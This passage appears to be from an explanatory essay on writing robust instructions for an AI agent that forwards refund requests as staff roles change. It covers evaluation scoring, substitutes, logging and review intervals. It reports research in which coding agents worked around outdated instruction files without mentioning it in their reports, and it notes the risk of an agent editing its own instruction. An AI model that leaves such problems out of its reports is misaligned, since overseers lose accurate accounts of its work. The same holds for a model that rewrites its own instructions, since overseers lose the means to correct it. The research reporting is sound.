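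| Omar acting for Ines | Directory gives his dates and limit | Directory names only Ines | Directory has him acting until March, Marta's message until January |
| Split between Ines and Omar | Directory lists each lead's refunds | Directory shows the old team under Ines | Both team pages list business refunds |

Nine states, two levels of stakes and three kinds of records make 54 combinations. Five versions of each, set in different companies, would give 270 scenarios, or 810 runs per model with three attempts at each. The 30 scenarios for each state are enough to distinguish an agent that handles half of them correctly from one that handles 90 percent correctly. Distinguishing 80 from 90 percent would take about 200 scenarios per model, so only the overall scores could support that comparison.

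The simulated colleagues should behave like busy people. The head of customer service might take two hours to reply, and sometimes might not know the answer. If Omar is sent a refund request by mistake, he might approve it without comment.

The researcher should score five things separately.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Matters that reach someone who may receive them and, if they need a decision, may make it |
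| Disclosure | People who could read confidential details without a right to, including everyone with access to a shared mailbox |
| Needless questions | Questions that the agent could have answered from records it was able to open |
| Delay | Hours until a suitable person accepts the matter, beyond the shortest time possible |
| Reporting | Substitutions that the agent reports to the instruction giver, with the real recipient and the reason |

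Scoring agents only on whether they find the right recipient would reward asking about everything. Suppose the records identify the right recipient for 80 of 100 unrelated refunds, the agent's best guess is right for half of the other 20, and every question gets a correct answer. If each question takes 15 minutes and each mistake wastes 50, as in the earlier examples, an agent that never asks loses 500 minutes to mistakes, and one that always asks spends 1,500 minutes on questions. An agent that asks only about the 20 unclear refunds spends 300. The last two agents find the right recipient every time, so only the number of needless questions distinguishes them.

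Reasonable managers may disagree about who should get a refund when a role is vacant. To build the answer key, the researcher could ask several experienced managers to list the acceptable recipients independently, then drop the scenarios on which they disagree. Wei and colleagues similarly excluded most results for managers who canceled without a written policy, because they saw no single right answer there.

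Each scenario should also have a second version in which the agent learns the state of the role directly, for example from a message that reads "The payments team has no lead." If an agent succeeds only in this version, it has trouble finding out what happened to the role. If it fails in both, it doesn't know what to do about a vacancy even when it recognizes one, so a better directory won't help.

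Anyone reporting results should name the harness as well as the model. In AM-Bench, the same change of harness raised one DeepSeek model's average success on the underspecified tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1, so a company can't assume that a model's score will hold in its own software.

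## How can the instruction be written so that it survives these changes?

In March, the head of customer service gave the agent this instruction: "Forward refund requests above $500 to the payments team lead." If she rewrites it in November, after some requests have gone to the wrong people, she could make seven additions.

| Addition | Wording | A case it resolves | A case it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
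| Purpose | "so that one person who had no part in the refund decides whether we pay it" | Ines and Omar share the role, so the agent asks one of them | Company policy requires both to approve |
| Function | "The lead means whoever now decides refunds of this size, whatever their title." | Ines has a new title and Greta has the old one | A school's refund fits neither the consumer team nor the business team |
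| Role record | "Look the person up in the staff directory each time, and check their limit in the payment system." | Ines has replaced Tomas | Nobody has updated the directory |
| Substitutes | "If there is no lead or the lead is away, ask the acting lead, then the department manager, then her manager." | Tomas has left and nobody has replaced him | The company has closed the whole department |
| Exclusions | "Never ask people to decide a refund that they requested, worked on or could gain from." | Marta has promised the refund to a friend | Marta's assistant entered the request, so Marta's name isn't on it |
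| Time limit | "If someone hasn't accepted a request within four working hours, withdraw it and ask the next person." | The lead is ill and has no automatic reply | Nobody on the list answers |
| Review date | "On 1 February, ask me whether this still applies." | The shop has stopped giving goodwill refunds | The company reorganizes on 2 February |

### Purpose, title and work

The purpose is probably the most useful addition, because it helps in cases she never thought of. If an outside company takes over the payments, for example, the agent can tell that forwarding a request there wouldn't get a decision from anyone at the shop.

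She should keep the title, which is quick to search for, but add a sentence saying that the work takes precedence over it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested a similar sentence on agents that write software. In the 40 small projects built for the test, the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. Without the sentence, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices. One of the two agents, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. With a sentence giving the code precedence, 91.4 percent of the choices matched the code.

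Their explanation is that the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. The refund agent also reads the directory through a tool, so it may keep looking for a "payments team lead" after the directory has shown that Ines does the work under another title. In all 40 projects, however, the file was the outdated source. A directory can be outdated too, so the agent should still ask if the directory conflicts with a recent announcement.

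The words "each time" matter because an agent can keep using something it read earlier. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Somebody lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. In *Experience Rot* (2026), when a tool changed without notice, agents that had used it before the change failed most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded.

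### Substitutes, exclusions and deadlines

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Emergency Services Sector Continuity Planning Suite Worksheet 2 Orders of Succession* (2024) is a template for emergency services that need to choose successors in advance. It recommends listing at least three successors for each position where possible, by title rather than by name. Each list should include the conditions for taking over and any limits on the successor's authority, and a particular office should keep it up to date.

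The shop may not need as many substitutes. Suppose each position on its list is empty or unsuitable 10 percent of the time. If these problems are independent, the lead and two substitutes are all empty or unsuitable 0.1 percent of the time. But one reorganization can make every position on the list empty or unsuitable at once. If there is also a 2 percent chance of that, the list fails about 2.1 percent of the time, and a third substitute lowers this only to about 2.0 percent.

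The exclusions should describe people by their connection to the refund. "Never send refunds to Marta" would also block refunds she has nothing to do with, and it would be useless once someone else had her job. Complaints about payments staff need a separate instruction, because an excluded person shouldn't even read them.

The time limit has to fit what the shop promises its customers. With four people on the list and four working hours for each, a request could wait two working days before the agent has tried everyone. If the shop promises an answer within one day, each person can have two hours at most. The limit should apply to accepting the request rather than deciding it, so that the agent doesn't reassign Ines's refund request while she waits for a photograph. Requiring acceptance also avoids the problem with sponsors in Microsoft Entra, where a manager can become responsible for an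 agent without knowing it.

### A fallback in respond.io

Respond.io sells software in which AI agents answer customers' messages and pass conversations to staff, following rules that users write in ordinary language. An example rule in Tan's *AI Agent Action* assigns a conversation to whoever is online in Team A, or to someone online in Team B if nobody in Team A is online. A shop could use its payments team as Team A and its finance team as Team B.

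But someone can be online without holding the role. If Tomas has moved to another department and nobody has removed him from the payments team, he may still receive the $800 request when he is online. Priya may also receive it, though she can't approve it. If Ines is offline for lunch, the agent may send finance a request that she could have approved an hour later. The rule suits questions that anyone in the team can answer while the customer waits. It is still an improvement on an earlier version of the product, in which agents couldn't see who was online, according to Tan in *Using AI Agent Actions*.

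Renaming a team can also break the instruction. Tan warns in *Using AI Skills* that an action fails if the name of a team or user doesn't match exactly, and that the agent doesn't automatically learn from a wrong assignment. Somebody has to correct its instructions. The agents also can't schedule an assignment for later, so the four-hour limit would probably need a separate timer or a person to check it.

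### What should the agent log and report?

When the agent sends a request to a substitute, it should log what it looked up, what it found, who received the request and in what capacity, and whether that person accepted it. An entry could read: "4 November, 10:12. $800 refund. Directory lists no payments team lead. Sent to Marta, department manager, limit $5,000. Accepted 11:05." If the request is a complaint, the log should leave out the accusation, because more people may be able to read the log than the complaint.

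The head of customer service should also ask agents to report problems with the instruction, because agents often work around a problem without mentioning it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) had coding agents fix bugs in projects whose instruction files contained an outdated line, such as a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the outdated path in 133 runs and found the current one in 130 of them. Only 21 of their final reports mentioned the problem, and none suggested correcting the file, but the agents had not been asked to do either. Xu and Wu's sentence did ask agents to point out inconsistencies, and they reported the ones they found in all 160 runs that included it.

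The head of customer service could write, "When you send a request to anyone but the lead, tell me who received it, why, and what I should change in this instruction." She should make the change herself, because an agent that edits its own instruction after one vacancy might make Marta the permanent recipient.

She should also replace an outdated line rather than just delete it. In one project that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, agents still went to an old folder in 20 of 80 runs after the researchers deleted the line mentioning it, apparently because the agents guessed the folder from the layout of the code. When the researchers corrected the line instead, no agent went there.

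### When should she review it?

Some events should prompt a review before the review date. She should check the substitutes as well as the lead when someone leaves. She should check whether the work stayed with the same person when someone gets a new title. The company could also announce each change once for all its agents, much as a substituted reference order does for Australian statutes.

A change in reporting lines can make someone unsuitable as an approver. If customer service moves into Marta's department, she will be approving refunds requested by people who work for her. An undelivered message is the most urgent of the four cases, because a customer is already waiting. The agent should first find a recipient for that request, then ask about the instruction.

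The agent can watch the directory for departures and changes in title or reporting line, but it won't notice everything. A request sent to Greta by mistake produces no error message, so a regular review is also needed.

How often to review depends on how many changes the agent misses. Let T be the number of months between reviews, k the cost of a review, λ the number of missed changes per month, n the number of refunds per month and L the loss from each wrong delivery. A missed change lasts T/2 months on average before a review finds it, so the expected cost per month is

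k/T + λnLT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2k/(λnL))

The best interval between reviews is about two and a half months if a review takes 15 minutes, there are 12 refunds a month, each mistake wastes 50 minutes and one change is missed every ten years. If one change is missed every two years, the best interval is about one month. She can review the instruction less often if recipients quickly return requests that aren't theirs.

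### No list can foresee every reorganization

The new instruction, including the reporting sentence, has about 140 words instead of ten, and it still doesn't cover everything. Suppose the company introduces software in June that decides refunds of up to $1,000. If the agent finds no person who decides an $800 refund, it may treat the role as vacant and send the request to an acting lead who no longer needs to see it.

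Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such gaps are unavoidable. They compare instructing an AI system to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify the right action in every situation, but economists and legal scholars have long held that writing one is routinely impossible. People can't imagine every situation, some terms take more effort to write than they are worth, and others depend on facts that nobody can check. The head of customer service may never have imagined approval software, may not have thought schools worth mentioning, and can't give the agent a reliable way to tell who "could gain" from a refund.

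People also leave contracts incomplete on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or to let a third party fill the gaps. Here, the review date allows for renegotiation, and escalation lets a manager fill the gaps. Renegotiating a contract can be expensive because one side may demand payment for agreeing to a change. A refund agent normally has nothing to bargain for, and a question takes only about 15 minutes, so its instruction can leave out much more than a contract can.

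Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that contracts have implied terms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows others would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. They conjecture that AI systems will need to fill such gaps from the norms of the people around them. The refund agent needs this ability to realize that it shouldn't send a complaint to the person it's about.

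Newer models can fill many ordinary gaps. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent. But when the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time. The head of customer service should therefore write down what is unusual about her shop, for example that the finance director decides all large refunds during the December sale. The agent will probably guess less well than these models did, because a contract contains far more clues than a short instruction.

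A longer list of substitutes can make matters worse, because someone has to maintain it. If each position on a list has a 10 percent chance of changing in a year, a list of seven has a 52 percent chance of containing at least one outdated entry by the end of the year, compared with 19 percent for a list of two.

Research on coding agents supports the same conclusion. In *Agent READMEs*, Li and Kashiwa (2025) examined 2,303 instruction files and found that they were hard to read and grew through frequent, small additions. The three outdated lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had remained through a combined 19 later edits to their files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that instruction files raised agents' costs by more than 20 percent on average without significantly improving their success. They recommend including only requirements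 that the agent can't find in the project's main documentation.

### The smallest set of clauses

For the refund agent, 74 words are probably enough:

> Forward refund requests above $500 to whoever now decides refunds of that size, normally the payments team lead. I want someone with no part in the refund to approve it. Look the person up each time. If you can't find one, or they don't accept within four working hours, ask the payments department's manager who should decide, or her manager if she is involved in the refund. Tell me when this happens, and what I should change.

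This version replaces the list of substitutes with one person to ask. If the company handbook names a deputy, the agent can look there, and the head of customer service doesn't have to maintain a second copy. The purpose now covers the exclusions, and she can put the review date in her calendar. When the approval software arrives in June and the agent finds nobody who decides $800 refunds, it asks Marta, who can tell it to leave them to the software.

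The short version leads to more questions. Each vacancy that the handbook doesn't cover takes about 15 minutes of Marta's time, which a list of substitutes might have saved. The short version is still worth using if vacancies are rare and she usually answers within the day. If the agent also works at night or handles emergencies, there may be nobody to ask, and a list of two or three substitutes is worth maintaining.
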